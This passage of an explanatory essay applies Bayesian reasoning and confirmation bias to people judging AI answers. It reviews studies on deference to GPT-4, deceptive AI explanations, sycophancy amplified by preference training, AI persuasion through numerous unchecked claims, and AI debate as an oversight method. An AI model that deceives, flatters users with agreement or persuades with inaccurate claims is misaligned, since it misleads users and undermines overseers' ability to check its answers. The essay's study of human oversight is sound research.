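After the reader decides that the columnist is probably unreliable, she might go back to his report and give it less weight. If she starts again from 0.8 but uses 0.34 as the probability that he is reliable, she ends up at 0.70 instead of 0.63.

This is a mistake, because the 0.63 already allows for the chance that he was guessing. Her trust fell to 0.34 only because he contradicted what she believed about coffee. If she uses the lower figure to protect that same belief, she counts the belief twice. The lower figure would be appropriate if he next wrote about an unrelated subject, such as vitamins.

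The error is easy to make because "he's probably unreliable, so I'll discount what he wrote" sounds sensible. It has larger effects when the evidence is mixed. Suppose two columnists who start out equally credible disagree about coffee. Their reports should cancel out and leave the reader at 0.80, but if she adjusts her trust in each columnist before weighing the reports, she will reach 0.87. The second reader, making the same mistake, will fall from 0.20 to 0.13, so the same balanced evidence will have moved the two readers further apart. *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), a blog post, recommends treating confirmation bias as a normal form of reasoning and asking when it fails. Double counting is a good candidate for such a failure.

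Bayes' theorem also rules out expecting one's confidence to rise on average. Before the first report arrives, the reader should assign a 0.62 probability to the columnist agreeing with her, which would raise her confidence to 0.90, and a 0.38 probability to the columnist disagreeing, which would lower it to 0.63. The average, weighted by probability, is exactly 0.80, the confidence she started with. Someone who can predict that reading about a subject will strengthen her opinion, whatever she reads, isn't following the theorem.

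Some philosophers think people can be reasonable even when they scrutinize one side harder. Thomas Kelly argued in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008) that how strongly evidence supports a claim depends partly on what other explanations of the evidence are available. A person who looks hard at an unwelcome study and finds a good alternative explanation is right to give the study less weight. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that such searches often produce evidence that is ambiguous in only one direction. For example, finding a flaw in an argument is clear evidence against it, but it is hard to know what to conclude from not finding one.

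These arguments justify how people respond to the flaws they have found. They give less support to someone who knows she has looked for flaws only in the studies she dislikes, because she should expect the studies she likes to have flaws she hasn't noticed.

### When the same evidence should push people apart

The two coffee readers always move in the same direction after a single report. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two rational people can move in opposite directions. Two people might glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that White is winning. One believes that Smith is playing White and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other believes that Jones is playing White and concludes the opposite. The direction in which the evidence moves each of them depends on what they already believe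 about another fact, in this case who is playing White.

Jern and his co-authors apply the idea to the death-penalty study. In one of their models, Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder and an 80% chance that most experts believe it doesn't. Bob has the opposite opinions. Both assume that a study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct answer if the experts are right, but that the experts' biases reduce that chance to 50% if they are wrong.

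Alice and Bob now read two studies that disagree. Two studies would disagree 18% of the time if the experts were right and 50% of the time if they were wrong, so the disagreement suggests that the experts are wrong. To Alice, that means the death penalty probably works, and her probability that it does rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

Those numbers nearly match the ones double counting produced for the coffee readers. Someone who knew only people's initial and final beliefs couldn't tell whether they had reasoned carefully from unusual opinions about experts or counted their beliefs twice. Jern and colleagues likewise claim only that the experiment can't rule out the possibility that the students reasoned like Alice and Bob. Their model also doesn't reproduce one detail. When supporters of the death penalty read the favourable study first, the unfavourable one slightly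 strengthened their belief. The original study doesn't report how much the answers varied, so this may have been chance.

The explanation seems a little convenient, because it requires students on both sides to think that experts disagree with them. When Jern and colleagues tried random probabilities in models that allow this kind of divergence, it appeared in only about 5% to 12% of trials. Rational people can diverge after seeing the same evidence, but in these models they usually don't. *Rational Irrationality*, a later study, fits models of this kind to experimental data on beliefs about climate change. A good fit would show that people could have been reasoning this way, but to show that they were, researchers would also have to ask them what they assume about experts and studies.

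### Why the defence doesn't apply to validity

Belief bias is still an error in syllogisms, where the only question is whether the premises guarantee the conclusion, however probable the conclusion is. In the 1983 experiments, believable and unbelievable conclusions were valid equally often, so believability gave no clue to validity.

People can sometimes tell from the facts they know that an argument is invalid. Anyone who knows that mice aren't insects already has a counterexample to the argument about insects, mice and oxygen. This works only if the reader also knows that the premises are true, and it never shows that an argument is valid.

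Prior belief matters when the question is whether an argument is sound. The 1983 argument that some cigarettes are not addictive is valid, so its premises can't both be true if all cigarettes are addictive. A reader who gives the conclusion a probability of 0.1 must give both premises together a probability of 0.1 or less, and may well decide that "no addictive things are inexpensive" is false. Doubting the premises in this way is sensible when reading a newspaper, but the instructions in these experiments ruled it out.

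### Telling wishes from beliefs

The defence of using prior beliefs also doesn't cover wishes. The coffee reader may trust the columnist less because she has reasons to think he is wrong, but her wish that he were wrong is not evidence about coffee. To find out whether people make this mistake, researchers have to separate what people want from what they already believe, and the two usually go together.

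*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticizes the two most common types of experiment. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but change whose politics its result suits. In the other, they keep the information the same but change which party endorses it. Changing the result also changes how surprising the study is, and changing the party also changes how much people trust the source, so even with random assignment, a difference between groups need not come from political motives. In an experiment of the first type, the coffee reader's trust would differ by 26 points (0.60 against 0.34), though she has no wishes at all. James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised the same problem in 2019 for research on climate change. People who want only to be accurate, but who disagree about which sources are credible,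 can respond to evidence just as people protecting their politics would.

Koehler's other study shows that the problem occurs in practice. As Gerber and Green describe it, he gave advanced science students beliefs about invented scientific issues and asked them to rate research on those issues. The students preferred research that agreed with their beliefs, although they had little reason to care who was right.

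One solution is to compare people who have the same beliefs but different interests. Ziva Kunda did this in a study of evidence linking caffeine to a disease that affects women. The coffee drinkers and non-drinkers started with roughly the same opinion about whether coffee was harmful, but the women who drank coffee found the evidence against it less convincing. In a similar study by Liberman and Chaiken (1992), evidence for the link made both groups of women more worried, but the non-drinkers' worry increased more. In another experiment that Gerber and Green cite, students were harder to persuade that their university should introduce proficiency exams if they would have to take the exams themselves. These results are hard to explain unless people's wishes affected their judgments, though people with the same opinion can still have different evidence. For example, a woman who has drunk coffee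 for years without getting ill has some evidence that a non-drinker lacks.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment in which people kept their different beliefs but read a message that would teach a rational person nothing about its source. He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers. For example, they estimated the murder and manslaughter rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency, given that it had been 54 per million in 2008. Participants chose a number that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their guess or that it was lower. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and participants estimated the probability that the source was truthful.

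Consider a Republican who guesses 60. She has just indicated that "higher than 60" and "lower than 60" are equally likely, so she should find either message equally believable. A Democrat who guesses 50 should respond in the same way to messages about 50. If the Republican trusts "higher" more than "lower", her prior belief about the murder rate can't explain it, because the message has been fitted to that belief. Thaler writes the possible influences as a sum:

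log odds that the source is truthful = log odds beforehand + log of the likelihood ratio + effect of the wish

The likelihood ratio is 1 for both messages, so its logarithm is zero. Any difference in trust between them should come from the last term.

Thaler's main analysis covered nine political topics and just under 900 people who preferred one party to the other. They thought messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it (standard error 0.6 points). The difference was clear on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, people trusted messages less than those favouring their party but more than those against it. He got the same result in a preregistered replication a year later.

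People also trusted the lying source more than the truthful one on political topics. Their wishes had probably already pushed their guesses in the direction they preferred, so the lying source told them that the answer lay even further that way. Half of the participants were allowed to change their guesses afterwards, and they more often moved away from the average guess than towards it, so messages that contained no useful information about who was lying had made them disagree more.

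The design depends on people's guesses being their true midpoints. Someone who initially thought the two sources equally likely, but saw a 54.5% chance that the answer lay on her party's side of her guess, would show the same 9-point gap without any wishful thinking. This could happen if, for example, people keep their guesses too close to the 54 in the question. Thaler gave them a financial incentive to report their true midpoint, and his checks suggest that misreporting doesn't explain the results. Another limitation is that he inferred people's wishes from their party instead of measuring them. Even so, the results are much stronger evidence of wishful thinking than the usual comparison of ratings.

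Researchers still disagree about how common such thinking is. Of the economic experiments Thaler cites on how people respond to good and bad news, three found that people gave more weight to good news and five didn't. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) concludes that earlier research doesn't justify claims that partisan bias is pervasive or inevitable. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) defends the view that party loyalty distorts how people think about politics. Thaler's results fit a position between these two. The effect appears on many topics, but a 9-point difference in trust is small enough that evidence could still change people's minds.

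### Two questions for a judge

Gerber and Green point out that people can call evidence unconvincing because its method is flawed or because other evidence contradicts it. A badly designed study linking smoking to lung cancer is unconvincing for the first reason, although its conclusion is true. A witness who says she saw the accused commit a crime is unconvincing for the second reason if ten others place him far away, even if nothing else is wrong with her testimony. Someone judging an argument may have to decide whether it supports its conclusion or whether the conclusion is probably true, and prior belief should count differently in each task.

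A judge deciding what is probably true should use her prior belief, once. In the signal detection model, this means moving her threshold. Suppose that arguments for true claims make a stronger impression on her than arguments for false ones, with a d′ of 1. If p is the probability that a claim is true before she hears the argument, and if wrongly accepting a claim is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, her best criterion is:

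c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

For claims that she thinks are 80% likely to be true, c is −1.39, which is very lenient. If 80% of them are true, she will judge 81% correctly, compared with 69% if she keeps her threshold at the midpoint. A shifted threshold therefore doesn't indicate poor judgement in this task. But nearly all of the benefit comes from what she already knew, since she would be right 80% of the time if she accepted every claim without reading anything.

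Her prior also has to be informative. If half of the claims are true, the same lenient threshold makes her right just 58% of the time. This matters when judges start out wrong as often as right, as Carro and colleagues arranged in their debate experiment.

Someone judging how well an argument supports its conclusion should set aside her belief in the conclusion and base her answer on the likelihood ratio. For the columnist's report against coffee, that ratio is 3 to 7, whether the reader's prior is 0.8 or 0.2. Two readers with those priors can disagree about coffee but should still agree about how strongly the report counts against it. They do need other knowledge, such as how often columnists get things wrong, and they may reasonably disagree about that.

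When asked how well evidence supports a conclusion, people often seem to answer whether they believe the conclusion. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, participants were told to rate arguments by how well the evidence supported the conclusion, but their ratings still followed their beliefs. The researchers note that this isn't necessarily irrational. Part of it may be reasonable, because participants couldn't check the evidence, and those who doubted a conclusion had some reason to doubt the evidence for it too. But people can judge how well evidence would support a conclusion without deciding whether that evidence is true.

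## Judging one AI system's answer or explanation

When a person checks an AI system's answer, her prior beliefs about the claim and about how often the system is right can both sway her. In the syllogism experiments, only beliefs about the claim mattered, because the arguments had no particular author. With AI systems, beliefs about the system can matter more, since people often ask them about things they have no opinion on.

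In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people about Lojban, an invented language that almost nobody knows. In one question, people had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed only in whether they used the word *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 answered that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream", so the sentence with *klaku* was right. A reader who has never seen Lojban can't tell whether those premises are true. But if she knows that the system gets three quarters of such questions right, she should give its answer a probability of 0.75 before she reads the explanation.

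The formula for c in the previous section then gives her best threshold. The table assumes that her d′ is 1 and that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one.

| System's accuracy | Best criterion | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts | Her accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| 75% | −1.10 | 95% | 73% | 78% |
| 95% | −2.94 | Over 99% | 99% | 95% |

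The reader in the bottom row is acting rationally, but she is almost useless as a check on the system because she accepts 99 of every 100 wrong answers. She should be stricter if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does three times as much harm, her best criterion for the 75% system is back at zero, and she will reject 31% of its right answers to catch 69% of its wrong ones.

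As with the cardiologist's views on coffee, a system's good record doesn't show that its explanation supports its answer. A reader who calls a poor explanation good because the system is usually right makes much the same mistake as someone who accepts the roses argument, and she can make it even if she has no opinion about Lojban.

### Questioning a system that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues used the system's own answers and told people that these were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Most researchers who study consultancy instead assign the system an answer to defend.

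In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question, and then gave their probabilities again.

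The average probability people gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 before the conversations to 0.81 afterwards. That isn't far above what the model's record justifies, since someone who starts at 0.53 and learns only that the model is right 75% of the time should end up at 0.77. But the conversations did little to help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, reliably below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

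In the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong, people ended up with the right answer 72 times. This implies that they accepted the model's answer about 82% of the time when it was right and up to 63% of the time when it was wrong, so their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was roughly 0.6. At that level, even a judge with the best possible threshold for accepting answers would score barely more than 75%. Changing how much people trusted the model could therefore hardly have made the team better than the model alone.

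Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer by itself. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions. The other 12 were mostly the result of accidents, such as people entering the opposite of what they meant.

Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Asking people to consider the opposite view is an old remedy for bias, and here it weakened deference.

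| | No prepared arguments | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical increase in the odds given to the model's answer | 5.0 times | 2.9 times |
| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance. The gain in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a gain confined to those questions would have to be 16 points to raise overall accuracy by four points.

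People who had read both arguments had reliably worse Brier scores, which measure how far their probabilities were from the truth. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model's high accuracy, which meant that people who confidently deferred to it scored better. The result might reverse with a less reliable system.

It is unclear whether the two arguments made people more discerning or only less trusting. People who read them moved less towards the model's answer, and the reduction wasn't reliably larger when the answer was wrong, which suggests they became less trusting overall. But Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right, though a general drop in trust should have caused one.

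Incentives had no detectable effect, but the test was weak because the reward gave participants no direct reason to get the four questions right. Half of them knew they could earn £6 if another run of the model, imitating their questioning, improved its score on a different set of questions by ten percentage points. Nobody earned it, though one person came within a fraction of a point.

### Looking things up

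People in the first study could check the model only against its own output. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's written answer, again after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

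Doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the 12 wrong ones. The same happened in the second of two waves of participants, when people earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, with people counting any page that supported part of an answer as support for the whole answer. The results don't show whether people searched for favourable pages or read ordinary pages too favourably.

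A reader who understands her evidence should, on average, lose confidence in a false claim as she learns more about it, so something went wrong. Bias may be the cause, but those 12 questions had misled GPT-4, and the pages that are easiest to find may mislead people on them too. The best check would be to have many people research the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers.

Ten other people worked without AI help, though that is too few for a firm comparison. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two got 50% and 58%. The 106 people's scores clustered around 74%, close to GPT-4's own 75%, as they would if most people accepted most of its answers. Seeing an answer may have raised the weakest researchers' scores and lowered the strongest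 researchers' scores.

Half of the 106 participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer. This group scored 73% and the other half 74%. In the first wave, the group with the questions did reliably worse, by about two points, but the difference disappeared in the second. Experts who reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers thought only about 40% of those questions were likely to help.

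These results seem to conflict with a well-known 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. They tested factual knowledge and reading comprehension. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual test, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6). A repeat of the experiment showed a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

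With that strategy, a person and a model can score higher together than either would alone, even if nobody spots a flaw in an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions, and the model gets 60% right whether or not she knows the answer. If she guesses on the questions she doesn't know, she scores 55% alone. If she defers to the model on those questions instead, they score 76% together. She no longer improves the score once the model knows everything she does.

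The message counts are only weak evidence that people did this, because people probably also send more messages about questions they find hard and get more of those wrong. On the reading test, the number of messages made no difference.

All of these models are old. The first study used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, according to its methods section, though its introduction names GPT-4. The second used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer systems make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so deferring to them is more sensible. They may also contradict themselves less, and most of the successful questioners had spotted the model's mistakes through its contradictions.

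### Explanations for wrong answers

An explanation could help people catch an error by giving them something to check, but it could also make the error more convincing. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this with 589 Americans in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others saw a label with an explanation. About half of the feedback was wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

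*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The explanations came from GPT-3, which was already outdated when the paper appeared, so a current system could presumably write more convincing ones.

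Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. These differences may be a poor measure of how persuasive deception is, because wrong feedback has more room to change people's ratings when their first ratings lean towards the truth. For example, someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point if the system honestly calls it true, but can move down three if the system calls it false.

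Some of the explanations were logically invalid. For example, GPT-3 defended an invented headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour with a different name. Even if the tour were real, the headline would not be true. If people notice that an explanation is invalid, it should persuade them less.

For false headlines, people apparently discounted invalid explanations. Belief was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = .02). For true headlines, the deceptive explanation argued that the headline was false, so an invalid one should have left belief higher. Belief was instead an estimated 0.31 points lower, though this could easily be chance (p = .13). Taken at face value, invalid explanations went with lower belief whichever way they argued, which you would not expect if people were responding to the logic.

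The study used only 28 headlines, each with a single deceptive explanation, which is another reason for caution. The comparison for false headlines rests on perhaps seven valid explanations and seven invalid ones, and the two groups of headlines may have differed in other ways. Danry and colleagues also treated thousands of ratings of the same few items as independent. They recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. Their result gives some hope that this would work, but it doesn't establish that people already use logic to resist a bad explanation.

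People who did well on a cognitive reflection test were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed the headline slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation.

### Raters who prefer agreement

People's bias can also affect the answers a system gives. Developers train systems on people's choices between answers, and if people choose answers that match their own views, the system can learn to give such answers. Researchers call this sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants in 2023 and proposed that human preference data was partly responsible.

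Newer evidence suggests that raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers to messages containing at least one claim. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user. The table shows how the preferred answer compared with the alternative.

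| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers imagining themselves as the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, and the gap was often largest in such cases. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in the first two datasets. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23 points in favour of the more agreeable answer in Chatbot Arena and 2 points in favour of the less agreeable one in Community Alignment. The datasets don't record what the raters believed, and an agreeable answer may also be politer or better written, so these gaps measure belief bias only indirectly.

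Even a weak preference can have a large effect once a developer trains a system on it. When the two answers in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, or with odds of 1.43 to 1. A reward model, which learns to predict such choices, would score agreement slightly higher. Developers commonly train the system to maximise that score, minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. If agreement were the only thing that affected the score, the best the system could do would be:

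odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × 1.43^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 35, so a system that originally agreed with 20% of users' claims would agree with 90%. This example shows how amplification works but isn't a forecast, because real reward models score many qualities at once and might learn to reward agreement only when the user is right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy grows if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-scoring answers.

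Models can also learn to agree inappropriately without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge in place of people. When the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Across 14 already trained models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces some sycophancy to which AI model generates the training examples.

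Whatever its source, sycophancy undermines the judge's second belief. Suppose a user tells the system that she gives a claim a probability of 0.6, and the system agrees with her. If she treats it as an independent adviser that is right 75% of the time, she will raise her probability to 0.82. But if the system would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, its agreement is not evidence, and she should stay at 0.6. Raising it would count her own opinion twice, as the coffee reader did when she discounted the columnist, except that here the second count looks like outside evidence.

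### Too stubborn or too easily moved

In experiments on political arguments, people mark down the arguments they disagree with, but stubbornness may not be their main failing as judges. They can still move towards the conclusion of an argument they rate poorly, and conversations with AI systems can change their views a great deal.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy proposals by text with an AI system or a human persuader, without telling them which. The AI systems raised agreement with the proposal by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared in advance and stood to win up to £1,000, raised it by about 8 points. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system,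 compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, AI raised donations by 21 pence out of a possible £1, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made only about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

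People also appeared largely unable to tell which claims were accurate. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). These findings are correlational, and participants had a median of only 14 minutes for a conversation. Still, they suggest poor discriminability, since people responded to how much evidence they received with little regard to whether it was true.

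The debaters had some advantage in these conversations because they had chosen the proposals they expected to argue most persuasively. Policy questions also have no answer key, so a person who changed her mind wasn't necessarily making a mistake. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about public opinion but much less so about oversight, because a rater or judge usually gives a verdict as soon as she has finished reading.

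For people checking AI systems, being persuaded too easily therefore looks like a larger risk than stubbornness, at least on questions where they start without a firm view. Recchia's participants moved towards the model's wrong answers, though only about half as far as towards its right ones, and Danry's moved towards false labels that came with no argument. Stubbornness is still a risk when a judge is confidently wrong and the system has to correct her, which a sycophantic system might not try to do.

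## Human judges of AI debates

AI debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but this may not give the honest debater enough of an advantage if the judge already favours the false answer.

Suppose a judge has an opinion before the debate and gets an impression from the debate of how well it stands up. Right opinions tend to stand up better than wrong ones, with a d′ of 1. If she is 80% sure of her opinion and sets her criterion to match, at −1.39, she will keep a right opinion 97% of the time but give up a wrong one only 19% of the time. A judge who starts out confidently wrong will therefore stay wrong in about four debates in five, even though the truth has a clear advantage. To test whether the truth has such an advantage, researchers have to record what judges believe beforehand and count changes both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

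Experimenters usually assign one debater a false statement, but the debater isn't lying if it believes the statement. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that such a debater may defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth. They recorded four models' opinions on 145 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, then had the models debate with a fifth model as judge. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinions. This gives some support to the assumption that lying puts a debater at a disadvantage, although the questions had no right answers and no humans judged the debates. When the researchers described the judge as someone with the opposite opinion and let the models choose a side, the models tended to choose the judge's side.

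The first experiments with human judges mostly avoided prior beliefs. As Carro and colleagues (2026) recount, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate did better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with AI debaters, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In both of these experiments, judges had a lot to learn from the debaters because only the debaters had read the text. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and gave the debaters no such advantage, debate was not consistently better than asking the judge for an answer directly.

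### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans with known views on COVID-19. Half held mainstream views. The other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

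Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false and how confident they were. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. Judges could ask questions in both. The AI systems could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false answer, but the judges couldn't check the pages. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

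| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The 15.2 and 4.7 points are gaps in accuracy between debate and consultancy. The paper's abstract calls them improvements in accuracy, which wrongly suggests that debate helped mainstream judges three times as much as sceptics. Debate improved accuracy by 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. The gap is larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them 7.5 points less accurate. The gap for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = .2), and neither was the difference between the two groups' gaps (p = .13).

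Comparing the two procedures is also risky because the judges weren't the same. All 68 did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The chosen judges started out only slightly more accurate, but they may have been better at following an argument. This difference between the judges doesn't affect the 6.9-point gain within the debates, but some of that gain may have come from thinking for longer, since nobody judged the claims twice without hearing arguments.

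The experiment is a weaker test of prior belief than it seems, because sceptics started out almost as accurate as mainstream judges. Their general views on COVID-19 did little to mislead them about these particular claims. The judges' confidence is more informative. Debate corrected judges who were wrong 62% of the time when their confidence was 40% or less, but only 33% of the time when it was 70% or more.

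### Giving way to a wrong consultant

In the consultancy sessions, nobody challenged the AI system on the judges' behalf. Rahman and colleagues divided these sessions by whether the AI system was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judges who were right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
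| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

In the second row, judges started with the right answer, and about half switched after hearing a case for the wrong one. In the third row, three quarters of the judges who started with the wrong answer accepted the consultant's correction. Altogether, the consultant disagreed with the judge in 223 sessions, and the judge switched to the consultant's answer in 133 of them (60%). These judges seem easy to persuade, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance.

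The judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.67. (Recchia's participants, who questioned a model about its own answers, performed almost identically.) At that d′, even a judge with the best possible threshold would be right only 63% of the time, so making these judges more suspicious of the consultant would have raised their accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

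When the consultant was wrong, it persuaded mainstream judges in 61% of sessions and sceptics in 39%. Perhaps people who trust scientific authorities are more easily fooled by an AI system that cites sources than people who distrust experts. The experiment wasn't designed to test that, and each judge contributed several sessions, so the difference is less certain than it looks.

### Beliefs about little-known technology

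The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues covered ten little-known developments, including exascale computers, which can perform a billion billion calculations per second. Participants first said whether such computers exist. They then chose between two more specific statements, for example that a computer called Frontier became the first public exascale machine in 2022, or that it was only the first public petascale machine, which would be a thousand times slower. Someone who thinks exascale computers don't exist will naturally choose the second statement, which is false.

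Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate. Accuracy among the 92 people in the main debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 people in the consultancy group, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

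With only 92 people, a final accuracy of 57.6% has a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 67%, so it isn't clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance. The evidence for debate comes from the change within the debate group, so it depends on that group's initial accuracy.

Starting below 50% means that people did worse than they would have by guessing, presumably because the false statements were written to fit a plausible mistake. The low start made improvement easier, since accuracy would have risen by nearly nine points if the debate had merely confused everyone into guessing. It may also have been partly due to chance, because the consultancy group faced the same kind of questions and started at 51.3%.

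Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before a group discussion. Their results can be added to the main group's.

| Group | People | Before the debate | After the debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main debate group | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16.3 points |
| Later discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 11.0 points |
| Later discussed it with two AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 3.8 points |
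| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 10.2 points |

With all groups combined, people finished with an accuracy of 58.6%, with an interval of about 53% to 64%, which is above chance. The gain is 10 points rather than the published 16, because the published figure comes from the group that started lowest and improved most. The people who changed their answers weren't just guessing again. Of these 83 people, 58 went from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. If the changes had been unrelated to the truth, about 40 would have gone from right to wrong.

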